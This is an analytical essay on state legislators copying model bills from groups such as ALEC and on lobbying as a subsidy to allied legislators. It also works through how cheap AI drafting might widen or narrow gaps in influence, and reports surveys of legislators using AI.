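Mary Kroeger, a political scientist, reached an apparently opposite result on the same question. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) reports her finding that legislators with more experience and resources are more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both results could be true. Suppose a committee chair introduces 60 bills, four of them from ALEC, and a newcomer introduces 12, two of them from ALEC. The newcomer depends more on ALEC (17% against 7%), but the chair has introduced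 twice as many of its bills. The share is the right measure of dependence, but the number matters more for the effect on law, especially if a chair's bills are more likely to pass.

### Does low capacity matter more for conservatives?

Because lobbyists mainly help their allies, Hertel-Fernandez's argument implies that the effect of capacity depends on ideology, and vice versa.

His predictions fit the idea. The most conservative legislators drew 35% of their bills from ALEC if they held no committee leadership position and 10% if they held at least three. Among the most liberal legislators, these positions made no detectable difference. Similarly, moving from the highest to the lowest level of professionalism added eleven ALEC laws in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

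But the models would produce much of this pattern even without an interaction, because their effects multiply odds rather than add percentage points. In the legislator model without an interaction term, holding three leadership positions multiplies the odds that a bill came from ALEC by about 0.29, whatever the legislator's starting share. That would lower a 35% share of ALEC bills to about 14%, a drop of 21 points, and a 5% share to 1.5%, a drop of less than four points.

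Hertel-Fernandez's two interaction terms are both statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient is −0.092 (standard error 0.087) for legislators and 0.008 (standard error 0.049) for states. The study is still evidence that conservatives with little support are the heaviest users of ALEC bills, but it leaves open whether losing staff increases a conservative's use of them proportionally more than a moderate's.

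Ideology mattered more than party. Moving from the most liberal legislator to the most conservative raised the predicted ALEC share by 22 points, while being a Republican added only seven. About 36% of the legislators who were not Republicans had sponsored an ALEC bill. In Jackman's later sample, nearly half of the Democrats' ALEC-like bills were about disclosing fracking chemicals, and none of the Democrats' bills reached a floor vote.

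### Why the evidence is correlational

These findings don't prove that more staff would mean fewer model bills. Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that to show this he would need a case where legislative capacity changed for reasons unrelated to legislators' views, which he didn't have. A state whose voters dislike government spending may both fund a small legislature and elect people who like ALEC's bills. Hertel-Fernandez controlled for ideology, but with only 49 states, no model can separate the effects of ideology and capacity very well.

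There are other explanations at the level of the individual legislator. A committee chair may sponsor many bills on behalf of agencies or the committee, which lowers the share of the chair's bills that come from ALEC even if the chair uses ALEC as much as before. Newcomers may also want a record to campaign on. Legislators "want to be able to point to something when they run for re-election," a speaker named Squires told journalists in the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory*. A ready-made bill would help a newcomer build that record even with plenty of staff.

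Using a single year is a further weakness. If well-staffed states had passed ALEC's bills earlier and had few left to pass in 1995, low capacity would appear to matter when it did not. There is moderate evidence against this, as states' ALEC totals for 1995 correlate at 0.43 with those for 2009 but only 0.21 with those for 2008. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin provide stronger evidence, having found the same association with part-time members, few staff and short sessions across 19 years of bills. They also conclude that enacting ALEC-derived bills lowered states' top income tax rates and increased income inequality. This claim is much harder to establish, because a state government that wants lower taxes may pass ALEC's bills and cut taxes anyway.

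Legislators' own accounts fit the capacity explanation. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, called ALEC a great resource for someone whose staff consisted of his wife, working half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week between sessions. Patrick Hope, a Democrat who co-chaired the progressive caucus in Virginia's legislature, said that even members of his caucus introduced ALEC bills, believing they were simply pro-business and hearing nothing about the effect on workers. "We don't have the staff, we don't know what we don't know," he said. Hope's account is more persuasive because he had no reason to promote ALEC and was describing a mistake by his own side.

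According to Good Authority's *ALEC has tremendous influence in state legislatures. Here’s why*, the average legislator in 17 states did legislative work half-time, earned about $16,000 a year and had one staffer.

### Copying from groups and copying from other states

A legislator without staff can copy a law from another state as easily as a model bill. To measure copying between states, Jansa and colleagues examined laws on 12 policies and scored each new law from 0 to 100 on its resemblance to the most similar earlier law from another state. The predicted score for the most professional legislature, California's, was about 21 points lower than for the least professional, New Hampshire's, using one index of professionalism, and about 14 points lower using another.

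Spending on staff was the most likely reason. It was the only component of professionalism that still had a significant effect when the researchers tested pay, session length and staff spending together. But the effect was not significant in a version of the model with weaker statistical assumptions, and the researchers call the finding suggestive.

States' laws were about nine points more alike where an organization had published a model bill on the subject. But less professional legislatures copied more whether or not a model bill existed, so the link with organized interests is less direct than Hertel-Fernandez's results alone suggest. Legislators who are short of help seem to copy whatever suitable text they can find, and groups benefit when the text is theirs.

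Legislatures with few resources seem to copy more than well-resourced ones mainly when bills are simple. *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2020) extended the comparison to 18 policies and found that legislatures with few resources rewrote complex policies about as much as well-resourced ones did. A complex law may need changes to fit a state's agencies and existing statutes, even when few people are available to make them.

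On some issues, interest groups do supply most of the shared text. Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, examined restrictions on insurance coverage for abortion and "stand your ground" laws, which widen the right to use deadly force in self-defense. They linked each state's law to the earlier law or model bill it most resembled. The most central text in the abortion network was a model bill written by Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group, and the most central text in the "stand your ground" network was a model bill written by ALEC.

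*Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies* (LaCombe, Audero and Spicka, 2025) examines state bans on gender-affirming care for transgender people and on conversion therapy, which is meant to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It found that states borrowed heavily from both interest groups and other states on both subjects, but that groups were more central to the spread of the bans on gender-affirming care. States also tended to copy from others with similar party control, ideology and legislative professionalism.

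The main contrary evidence comes from *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (Kroeger, Karch and Callaghan 2022), which compared more than 2,400 state bills challenging 12 national policies with one another and with more than 1,000 model bills. Legislators were more likely to develop a bill internally or take it from another state than to use a model bill. The paper concludes that cases in which special interests exploit the states to advance partisan goals are "far from the norm."

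Challenges to national policy are a natural subject for national advocacy groups, so if model bills are a minority even there, they are probably a minority in most areas of state law. This is consistent with the 1% found in the large counts.

Garrett and Jansa's finding doesn't really contradict that of Kroeger and colleagues. Garrett and Jansa chose two issues on which a national group was known to be promoting a model, and they looked only at laws that passed. Kroeger and colleagues looked at bills on 12 policies, whether or not a strong campaign was behind them. A few groups can dominate the text on the issues they care about most, with real effects on tenants or patients, even if most bills contain none of their language.

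The categories also overlap. Florida passed a stand-your-ground law in 2005, ALEC turned it into a model bill, and Oklahoma passed its own version in 2011. Oklahoma's law has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with ALEC's model, according to Jansa and Garrett, and 0.88 with Florida's law, according to Jansa and colleagues. A rule that credits the closest match would credit ALEC, although the provision was already law in Florida. Jackman points out that many ALEC models began as state laws. The fracking disclosure model was first a Texas law, and the model against sanctuary cities was first an Arizona one.

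The count can also be too low. If Idaho copies a Utah law that Utah took from a model bill, the closest match may be Utah's text, and the count then misses the group's part in it. A bill that a lobbyist wrote for one state alone may match nothing and look like the legislature's own work. Kroeger's other research suggests that this happens. According to the Rooney Center's *Mary Kroeger (University of Rochester)* (2019), she has measured how common group-sponsored bills are in California, and her projects together show that groups play a large part in drafting and advancing bills. Her 2022 result is good evidence that model bills supply a minority of the text, but weaker evidence that legislatures write the rest unaided.

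### The case for model bills

Most legislators who use model bills see nothing wrong with them. Reporters for the 2019 investigation interviewed 44 legislators who had introduced or signed on to one. According to the Center for Public Integrity's summary, their reasons were that copying saves time, that the groups that write the bills have studied the subject longer than a legislator can, and that some laws work better when they are the same across states.

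The last reason, uniformity, is the strongest, but only for some laws. One model made it easier for doctors to work in several states, which is impossible unless those states pass compatible laws. Zimmerman notes in the Yale Law Journal that public bodies write model state acts for similar purposes, sometimes with the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts uniform laws for the states. Uniformity is a much weaker reason to copy a limit on compensation for injured nursing-home residents, because Wisconsin's limit benefits the industry just as much whatever Iowa does.

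Expertise is also a benefit, and model bills often have aims that few people would oppose. Some of the copies in the 2019 count required sex offenders to register or made it easier for members of the military to vote. Charles Siler, who used to work for the Goldwater Institute, said that copying was "not inherently bad" and depended on the idea and the people behind it. Critics of ALEC would find it hard to disagree, since progressive groups also write model bills.

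Many legislators do not know whose expertise they are getting from a model bill, although the defence of these bills assumes that they do. Of more than 50 sponsors USA TODAY interviewed, half knew they had sponsored model legislation. Twenty either did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill, and five insisted that the bill was their own work even though long passages matched a model almost word for word.

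Thomas Murt, a moderate Republican in Pennsylvania, sponsored more copied bills than any other legislator in the country, with 72 between 2010 and 2018. He said he was stunned to learn this. He was the main sponsor of only one, a smoking ban from the liberal State Innovation Exchange, and co-sponsored the rest. Pennsylvania House members recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and its author's name. After the reporters showed him the list, Murt said he would reconsider his support for two ALEC bills, one of which protected a company from asbestos claims. Disclosure might therefore have changed his decision on only two of the 72 bills, but they include the kind that critics worry about most.

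Titles can also mislead legislators. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act, which legislators introduced in at least 32 states and passed in 12, required people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before they could sue a company. It did not require companies to disclose which products contained asbestos. Supporters argue that the trust requirement makes the claims process more transparent, but a legislator who read only the title would probably expect something else.

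Model bills can also conflict with what a state's voters want. Arizona legislators used model bills to help expand school vouchers in steps until every student was eligible. In 2018 voters rejected the universal program by 65% to 35%. Within hours, the Goldwater Institute and another group behind the expansion said they would keep supplying proposals to lawmakers. Legislatures can misjudge their voters without model bills, but model bills come from organizations that voters cannot remove and that can keep supplying proposals after a defeat.

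### Do copied laws work less well?

Copying can introduce mistakes. Jansa and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Indiana's 2015 religious freedom law combined provisions from South Carolina and Texas in a way that left room for businesses to discriminate against gay and transgender customers, and the legislature had to correct it almost at once. Neither case shows how often such errors happen, and original drafts contain errors too.

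Robert Dorrell and Joshua Jansa have tried to measure the overall effect of copying on how well laws work. As Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* reports, they looked at three policies that nearly every state had adopted: laws against bullying, bans on vaping by young people, and a model law to encourage organ donation. They estimated how much of each state's law came from elsewhere and compared this with federal survey data on bullying and vaping and with the number of registered donors. Copying was associated with about a 12% reduction in success.

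Jansa's explanation is that negotiating a law brings in the people who will have to carry it out, so they notice problems early and are more willing to make it work. But states with few legislative staff may also have weak agencies, in which case they would copy more and enforce less even if copying itself did no harm. Dorrell and Jansa's study does not identify the cause. Jansa also stresses that a copied law did better than no law at all, which matters for part-time legislators, whose realistic alternative to copying may be to do nothing.

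It was fairly clear what success meant for the three policies because almost everyone shares their goals, but it is unclear for many model bills. Right to Try was a very successful campaign, but the Food and Drug Administration already approved more than 90% of requests for unapproved drugs under an older program. When reporters asked the Goldwater Institute who had used the new laws, it could point to two patients and a Texas doctor whose trial had involved 200 patients.

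Other model laws may have their main effect through the courts. *Courts-First Federalism* (Yingling and Mallinson, 2024) found that the US Supreme Court agreed to review 17% of the ALEC model laws in its sample, compared with 1% of other cases. The Court is more likely to take an interest in laws that challenge federal power, whoever writes them, so ALEC's authorship may not explain the difference. But a group that wants to change constitutional law may gain more from a state law that reaches the Supreme Court than from one that is never challenged.

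## Why outside groups supply drafts, and what cheaper drafting changes

A company that pays lawyers to write a bill and then gives it to a legislator presumably expects a return. Political scientists used to explain lobbying mainly as exchange, in which groups buy votes, or as persuasion, in which they change legislators' minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that lobbyists mostly give free work to legislators who already agree with them. A draft bill is an example of such work, so the theory can help predict what happens when drafts become nearly free.

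### Exchange, persuasion and subsidy

In exchange theories, a group makes a campaign contribution and the legislator votes its way in return. Nobody can enforce such a deal, and the sums look far too small to buy a vote. Hall and Deardorff cite Thomas Stratmann's work on political action committees (PACs), which raise money for candidates. He estimated that farm PACs won votes on the 1985 farm bill by increasing their contributions by only $180, and on the 1990 bill by $130. PACs also give most to legislators who would have voted their way anyway, and think tanks with no money to give still get meetings.

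Most studies find that lobbyists concentrate on their allies, avoid their opponents and approach undecided legislators only occasionally. Persuasion theories start from the fact that lobbyists know things legislators don't, such as what voters in a district think. But if lobbying worked mainly by changing minds, lobbyists would concentrate on the undecided. A legislator who only has to vote yes or no can also get advice from party leaders and colleagues, and hardly needs a lobbyist's long reports.

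Neither theory explains well why groups supply bill text. A legislator who opposes a bill has no use for a draft of it, and one who is selling a vote doesn't need to write anything. A draft is useful mainly to someone who wants the bill and lacks the time to write it. Hall and Deardorff call this kind of help a legislative subsidy. Their account fits Hertel-Fernandez's finding that conservatives with little support relied most on ALEC's bills.

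They expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is fairly rare. Contributions may help a lobbyist get a call returned, and the lobbyist can then use the call to offer help.

Groups seem to pay more for lobbyists' work than for campaigns. Saylor Academy's *Lobbying, Special Interests, and "Buying" Influence* reports that they spent $3.5 billion on federal lobbying in 2012 and gave about $1.55 billion to campaigns over the two-year election cycle. This only weakly supports the subsidy theory, because the law limits contributions to candidates but not spending on lobbying.

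### The legislator's budget

Hall and Deardorff treat a legislator's office like a household with a limited income, except that it spends effort instead of money. The legislator divides this effort between one issue, A, and all other issues, O, to get the highest value of

U = (O^ρ + (wA)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here w is how much she cares about issue A, and ρ sets how readily she gives up progress on one issue for progress on another. Lobbying leaves w alone and adds to the effort available for A:

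A = r(e + g + me)

The legislator puts e units of their own effort into the issue, and each unit of effort produces r units of progress. The lobbyist can give a fixed amount of help, g, which Hall and Deardorff call a simple grant, or m units of help for each unit of the legislator's own effort, which they call a matching grant.

Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours a month and spends 20 on drones over farms and 80 on everything else. A farm lobby gives it 10 hours of finished work on drones, with no conditions. The office now has 110 hours, and if it keeps the same proportions, drones get 22 and everything else gets 88. The office has cut its own work on drones from 20 hours to 12, so the lobby's 10 hours add only two to the total spent on drones.

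The same gift to a colleague who already spends 60 of her 100 hours on drones would produce six extra hours. In general, the gain from a small simple grant is proportional to the share of effort the issue already gets. The theory therefore predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, which would look pointless if lobbying were persuasion.

Suppose the lobby instead offers half an hour of work for every hour the first legislator spends on drones. If she keeps spending 20 hours, the lobby adds 10 and the issue gets 30 in total. If she is more willing to switch between issues (ρ = 0.5 in the formula), she spends 27 hours and the lobby adds 14, so the issue gets 41, but her other work falls from 80 hours to 73.

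Hall and Deardorff think the matching grant is closer to real lobbying, because only the legislator can introduce a bill, recruit colleagues and push it through committee. A draft can work either way. It frees her staff for other things if she was going to write the bill anyway, but if she would never have started on it, the draft is useless until she puts in hours she would have spent on something else.

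Lobbying can therefore make representation less equal without corrupting anyone. The legislator sincerely supports the bill, but the constituents whose problem was next on her list lose out, and neither she nor they may ever find out. Hall and Deardorff consider the opposing argument that lobbyists increase the total work a legislator can do for constituents, and that public interest groups provide this help too. They answer that groups with more money can provide more of it. Any hours this help frees for other constituents reduce the inequality but do not remove it.

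Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, tested the theory on American tariffs from 1989 to 2016. In their model, lobbying gives a legislator more influence over policy without changing what she wants, so other industries in her district also benefit. They used changes in district boundaries, because these change which industries share a legislator. Industries received higher tariffs when they shared districts with other large industries that had strong reasons to lobby. A two-standard-deviation rise in their measure of this overlap was associated with a tariff increase equal to 17% or 24% of the average tariff, depending on how they measured tariffs.

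They also looked at bills that lift tariffs on narrowly defined products. Legislators whose local industries wanted many of these bills also sponsored more of them for other industries. That would be expected if free work on one subject leaves legislators more time for others, but a legislator who became good at tariff bills might do the same. The spillover went to other industries in the district, some of them politically weak, so it provides little evidence about whether tenants or patients would benefit.

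If a chatbot can write a passable draft, a lobbyist's draft is worth less to a legislator. But the subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe also includes policy analysis and political intelligence, such as head counts, warnings about how colleagues will react and advice on procedure. Much of that intelligence comes from private conversations that AI models can't access, so lobbyists who have it keep most of their advantage.

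### How unequal the suppliers are

Federal lobbying spending reached about $5.3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Totals vary with the counting method. Lobbying firms report what each client paid them, and companies that lobby file similar reports, so the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* warns against simply adding the two. In the third quarter of 2026, some firms had record revenue while others' federal lobbying income fell, according to Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms*.

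State lobbying is also a large business. Clients in California paid lobbying firms more than $91 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms exceeded $91 million in Q3*. That total excludes the cost of lobbyists whom companies employ directly. Knapp (2026) reported in The Jersey Vindicator that lobbying in New Jersey cost a record $110.6 million in 2025.

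*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is still the best source for comparing different kinds of groups. It uses data on the 1,244 organizations that were major participants in 98 federal policy issues between 1999 and 2002. The table gives averages for each type of group. "Former officials" are recent government officials who lobbied for the group, and "high-level allies" are congressional party leaders or the White House.

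| Type of group | Lobbying spending | Hired an outside lobbyist | Former officials | High-level allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations | $1,048,320 | 78% | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Trade associations | $1,261,465 | 69% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Professional associations | $980,285 | 44% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Unions | $475,559 | 45% | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Citizen groups | $177,841 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The average corporation spent about six times as much as the average citizen group. Corporations and trade associations together outspent citizen groups almost nine to one, based on average spending multiplied by the number of groups. Citizen groups had more allies than corporations among ordinary members of Congress and lower-level officials (an average of 3.2, against 2.4), so they had legislators willing to introduce a bill, but they had fewer allies among the people who decide which bills advance.

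Reported spending probably understates the gap. Trade associations can pay for advocacy that does not count as lobbying under disclosure law, as The Intercept's *Business Group Spending on Lobbying in Washington Is at Least Double* (2019) showed using tax returns. The American Petroleum Institute, for instance, listed $15 million for "advocacy consulting".

Lobbying about AI itself is a recent case. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), written for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, draws on a search of federal disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. The search found 3,570 people who had lobbied on these subjects in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Because several clients can hire the same lobbyist, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted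 for 82% of the 6,110 pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy organizations and other clients accounted for the rest. The 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists were all companies or corporate trade groups.

The 26% overstates AI's share of lobbying, because one mention in one filing was enough to be counted. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, between 2% and 3% of the $5.3 billion total. The 82% is more informative, though it counts people rather than money. Meta alone spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

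### Does the richer side win?

Baumgartner and colleagues found surprisingly little sign that these differences in money decide policy. They asked lobbyists to name the last federal issue they had worked on, which gave a sample of ordinary lobbying instead of famous fights. They then identified everyone on each side and followed the issues for about four years.

The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. For individual groups, no measure of resources correlated with success as highly as 0.10. When the researchers added up each side's resources, support from committee leaders and senior agency officials was one of the few that mattered, with correlations of only 0.10 to 0.18.

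*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign that failed despite having almost every advantage. Phone companies wanted to repeal a 3% federal tax on phone bills, which Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups backed them, including consumer groups and Mexican American organizations, and nobody organized against them. The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, the president vetoed a spending bill that contained the repeal, and by the next session the budget surplus that had made the repeal affordable was gone.

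Baumgartner and colleagues give several reasons why money had so little visible effect. When one side spends heavily on a big issue, the other side usually responds. Rich and poor groups also often work together, as they did on the phone tax, and the correlation between a group's lobbying spending and its allies' spending was only 0.17. Everyone on a side gets the same result. Policy is also hard for anyone to change, since about 60% of the issues saw no change in four years.

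The researchers don't conclude that money is unimportant, and they point out that existing law already reflects earlier lobbying, so a rich industry may be defending what it won years ago. Many issues also never reach the agenda. One lobbyist complained to them that an ally in Congress had voted the right way but would not lead the fight, because he wanted to raise money from high-tech companies.

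Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues with a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who recorded the positions of leading interest groups and industries on about 2,000 policy questions and found that these predicted outcomes much better than public opinion did. The two results are compatible because Gilens and Page compared powerful organizations with the general public, while Baumgartner and colleagues compared organized sides with each other. A citizen group may have a fair chance against an industry once it joins a policy dispute, but people with no group to represent them may still lose to both.

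Serlin and You offer a different explanation for small estimates of lobbying's effect, at least in trade policy. If lobbying by one industry also helps its neighbors that don't lobby, comparing the two will make lobbying look less effective than it is.

The spending comparison also covers only 64 issues, so the 52% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The result is consistent with the richer side winning 60% of the time, but not 80%.

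The comparison covers only issues with opposing sides, which is a more serious limit for the study of bill drafting. Leech and colleagues left out the 17 of their 98 issues that had no active conflict. Their sampling also favored issues that many groups were working on. In an earlier study of 137 issues, Baumgartner and Leech found that the busiest 5% attracted more than 45% of the lobbying and the quieter half less than 3%. Much of what people fear from cheap drafting would happen in that quieter half. One example is microlegislation, a small provision or amendment that serves a narrow interest, often without showing whom it benefits. If no other group notices the provision, competition can't cancel out a rich group's money.

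The interviews are also more than twenty years old. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same 98 issues to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground on citizen groups.

### A worked example

To see how cheaper drafting affects unequal groups, suppose a bill campaign initially costs 50 for drafting and 50 for advocacy, which includes finding a sponsor, meeting legislators and testifying. A rich group with 1,000 to spend can run 10 campaigns, while a poor group with 60 can't run any.

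If AI cuts the cost of drafting to 1, a campaign costs 51, so the rich group can run 19 campaigns and the poor group can run one. The poor group's share of campaigns rises from 0 to 5%, but the gap between the groups grows from 10 campaigns to 18.

Whether this counts as progress depends on what the bills do. If they compete for the same votes and committee time, each group's share matters more. If each one is a separate tax exception that the public pays for, nine more from the rich group are a real loss that one from the poor group does little to offset. Most bills fail. At the passage rate ALEC claimed for 2009, about one in seven, the rich group could expect 2.7 laws instead of 1.4. The poor group would have spent nearly all its money on a campaign with a six-in-seven chance of failure.

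The poor group's share rises only because the group could not afford a campaign at 100 and can afford one at 51. A group with 40 would still run no campaigns. A group with 200 would already have been running two, and with cheaper drafting it would run three against the rich group's 19. Its share would fall slightly, from 17% to 14%, because of rounding. Apart from rounding, cheaper drafting multiplies both groups' campaigns by the same number and leaves their shares unchanged.

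The number of groups near the threshold therefore matters a great deal. Twenty poor groups with 60 each could run 20 campaigns between them, one more than the rich group. (They could also have pooled their money before AI and run 12, but getting twenty organizations to agree on a bill has costs of its own.)

The example so far assumes that the legislature takes up every bill. Suppose instead that it has room for only 10, perhaps because its lawyers can check only so many drafts. If it chooses at random among the 20 bills, the rich group gets 9.5 places on average and the poor group 0.5, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 9. If committee chairs start with people they know, the rich group may take all 10 places, and the poor group will have wasted 51.

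A fixed limit can also hurt people who belong to neither group. A legislature with room for 20 bills might once have taken 10 from the rich group and 10 that legislators had developed themselves. After the price falls, 30 bills compete for the 20 places. Random selection would on average give 12.7 places to the rich group, 0.7 to the poor group and 6.7 to the legislators' own bills, so the rich group's gain would come entirely from the legislators' own bills.

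Advocacy may also become more expensive as drafts multiply, because each group has to work harder to get a meeting. Suppose each campaign beyond the tenth adds 1 to the advocacy cost of every campaign. The rich group would then run 16 campaigns and the poor group one, at a cost of 58 each, which is just within the poor group's budget of 60. If each extra campaign adds 2 instead, the rich group can run 15 at a cost of 61 each, and the poor group again can't afford any.

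| Assumptions | Rich | Poor | Poor share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting costs 50 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| Drafting costs 1 | 19 | 1 | 5% | 18 |
| Drafting costs 1, twenty poor groups | 19 | 20 | 51% | −1 |
| Drafting costs 1, room for 10 bills, random choice | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 9 |
| Drafting costs 1, room for 10 bills, known groups first | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| Drafting costs 1, advocacy rises by 1 per extra campaign | 16 | 1 | 6% | 15 |
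| Drafting costs 1, advocacy rises by 2 per extra campaign | 15 | 0 | 0% | 15 |

### When the gap widens and when it narrows

Cheap drafting does most to narrow the gap in influence between a rich group and small ones when many small groups can pay for advocacy and lack only a draft. The gap also narrows more if legislators choose bills without favoring people they already know. It widens when the legislature has room for all the extra bills, or when the rich group's bills displace those that legislators write themselves. It also widens when extra drafts make legislators' attention so hard to get that small groups drop out.

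The example probably overstates drafting's share of the cost of a campaign, which it sets at half. If drafting cost 5 out of 100, cutting it to 1 would leave the rich group with 10 campaigns and the poor group with none. Nobody seems to have published the real proportion. But in the data of Baumgartner and colleagues, corporations differ from citizen groups mostly in ways unrelated to writing bills, such as having former officials on the payroll and allies among party leaders. This suggests that advocacy costs more than drafting, and that fewer groups are just short of affording a campaign than the example implies.

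Small groups have some ways around the cost of advocacy. A tenants' group can join a coalition whose richer members pay for the lobbyists, as the consumer groups did on the phone tax, though the richer members will have a large say in what the bill contains. It can also concentrate on defeating bills, which is usually easier than passing them.

Groups can oppose only the bills they notice. If the rich group in the example uses its nine extra campaigns for prominent bills, other groups will probably organize against many of them, and the results may be close to the even split that Baumgartner and colleagues found. It may face no opponents if it instead campaigns for nine short amendments on subjects nobody else follows. A one-paragraph amendment also needs much less advocacy than a full bill, so the group could campaign for far more than nine.

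## What AI offers legislators with few staff

Lobbyists' drafts are valuable partly because many legislators have nobody else to ask for help. If a chatbot can do the research and drafting that lobbyists now do for free, legislators could depend less on organized interests, even if small groups gain little. This looks like the most promising way for AI drafting to narrow the gap in influence.

### Staff, pay and experience

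Kousser (2025) writes in *Importance of State Legislatures Then and Now* that the reformers who modernized state legislatures in the twentieth century wanted them to design their own bills, with expert staff as a counterweight to lobbyists. He counts 10 professional legislatures, 28 hybrid ones and 12 citizen legislatures, whose members typically have another job.

The number of legislative staff stopped growing in the 1990s. States had 16,930 permanent staff in 1979, 27,822 in 1996 and 27,567 in 2009, according to the Montana Legislature's *Permanent Staff*, which reproduces figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). NCSL's 2021 census of everyone who works during a session counted just over 33,000 people in the states, the District of Columbia and five territories, 1% fewer than in 2015. Twenty-nine states reported a decrease. Temporary staff fell from 37% of the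 total in 1979 to 15%, partly because legislatures made session jobs permanent, so the fall in numbers since 1996 may overstate the loss of expertise.

Staff are also spread very unevenly across states. New York, California and Pennsylvania employ almost a quarter of them, or about 14 per legislator. The table shows the number of staff during the session in six other states. The earlier counts come from the Montana Legislature's *Total Staff During Session*, and NCSL published the 2021 figures only as ranges.

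| State | Legislators | Staff, 1979 | Staff, 2009 | Staff, 2021 | Per legislator, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 63 | 205 | 601 | 500–999 | 8–16 |
| Texas | 181 | 1,486 | 2,388 | 1,000–2,000 | 6–11 |
| Washington | 147 | 920 | 846 | 500–999 | 3–7 |
| Vermont | 180 | 65 | 86 | 100–299 | 0.6–1.7 |
| South Dakota | 105 | 135 | 106 | 25–99 | 0.2–0.9 |
| New Hampshire | 424 | 140 | 179 | 100–299 | 0.2–0.7 |

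Legislators in the last three states share a small central staff, some of whom are clerks or technicians. A member who complains of having no staff usually means that nobody works for that member alone.

Pay is low too. Part-time legislators earned an average of $21,217 in 2024 and full-time ones $89,608, according to NCSL (2024). Ballotpedia's *Comparison of state legislative salaries* gives a slightly lower part-time average of $18,449 for 57% of a full-time job, which is equivalent to about $32,000 a year for full-time work. *When Lawmakers Leave Office* (Institute for Responsive Government, 2026) cites a survey in which about 80% of legislators said their salary was below the cost of living in their state. If low pay drives out experienced members, newcomers replace them, and newcomers relied most on ALEC in Hertel-Fernandez's data.

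Congress has far more staff, but it has lost specialists. The House employs about 9,000 people, the same as thirty years earlier, and the Senate had about 5,700 in 2020. In 1995 the House cut its committee staff by about a third, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has contrasted lobbyists who use AI to digest the annual defense bill in "just a few clicks" with staffers who are still searching it by keyword.

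### How many legislators use AI

The surveys of AI use are small. In NCSL's, 20% of legislative staff said they used generative AI at work in 2024 and 44% in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025). The 2024 figure comes from only 79 responses.

Route Fifty also reports that 16 respondents in each year's survey said their office had an AI policy, while McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome* reports that the share of offices with a policy rose from 20% to 23.5%. Both can be right if the 2025 survey had about 68 responses. In that case, the share rose only because fewer people answered, and the doubling in AI use was from about 16 people to 30. Actual use may well be higher, because the survey counts only those "willing to admit that they're using this," as Will Clark of NCSL points out.

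In March 2026, 40 of Ohio's 132 legislators answered an anonymous poll, and most of them said they used AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). The largest survey covers 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, though many work in agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that six in ten used AI at least daily, and that 27% said it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% against 57%). If the same is true in the states, AI is spreading fastest in the party that uses ALEC most.

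None of the published results show whether any legislator used AI in place of a lobbyist's help. The only evidence on this is what individual legislators say they do.

### Surveying other states' laws

Amber Hulse, the South Dakota senator, had two days in the 2026 session to find out which states require people to contact the authorities when someone threatens suicide. A colleague had drafted a bill that would make failing to do so a crime. Hult reports that Hulse used AI summaries to work out where to look, and that the colleague used her research to amend his bill, which still failed because of objections to the policy. Hulse is a lawyer who was "paid handsomely" to do such 50-state surveys by hand as a law student. Before AI, a legislator without her training might have asked a lobbyist for this research.

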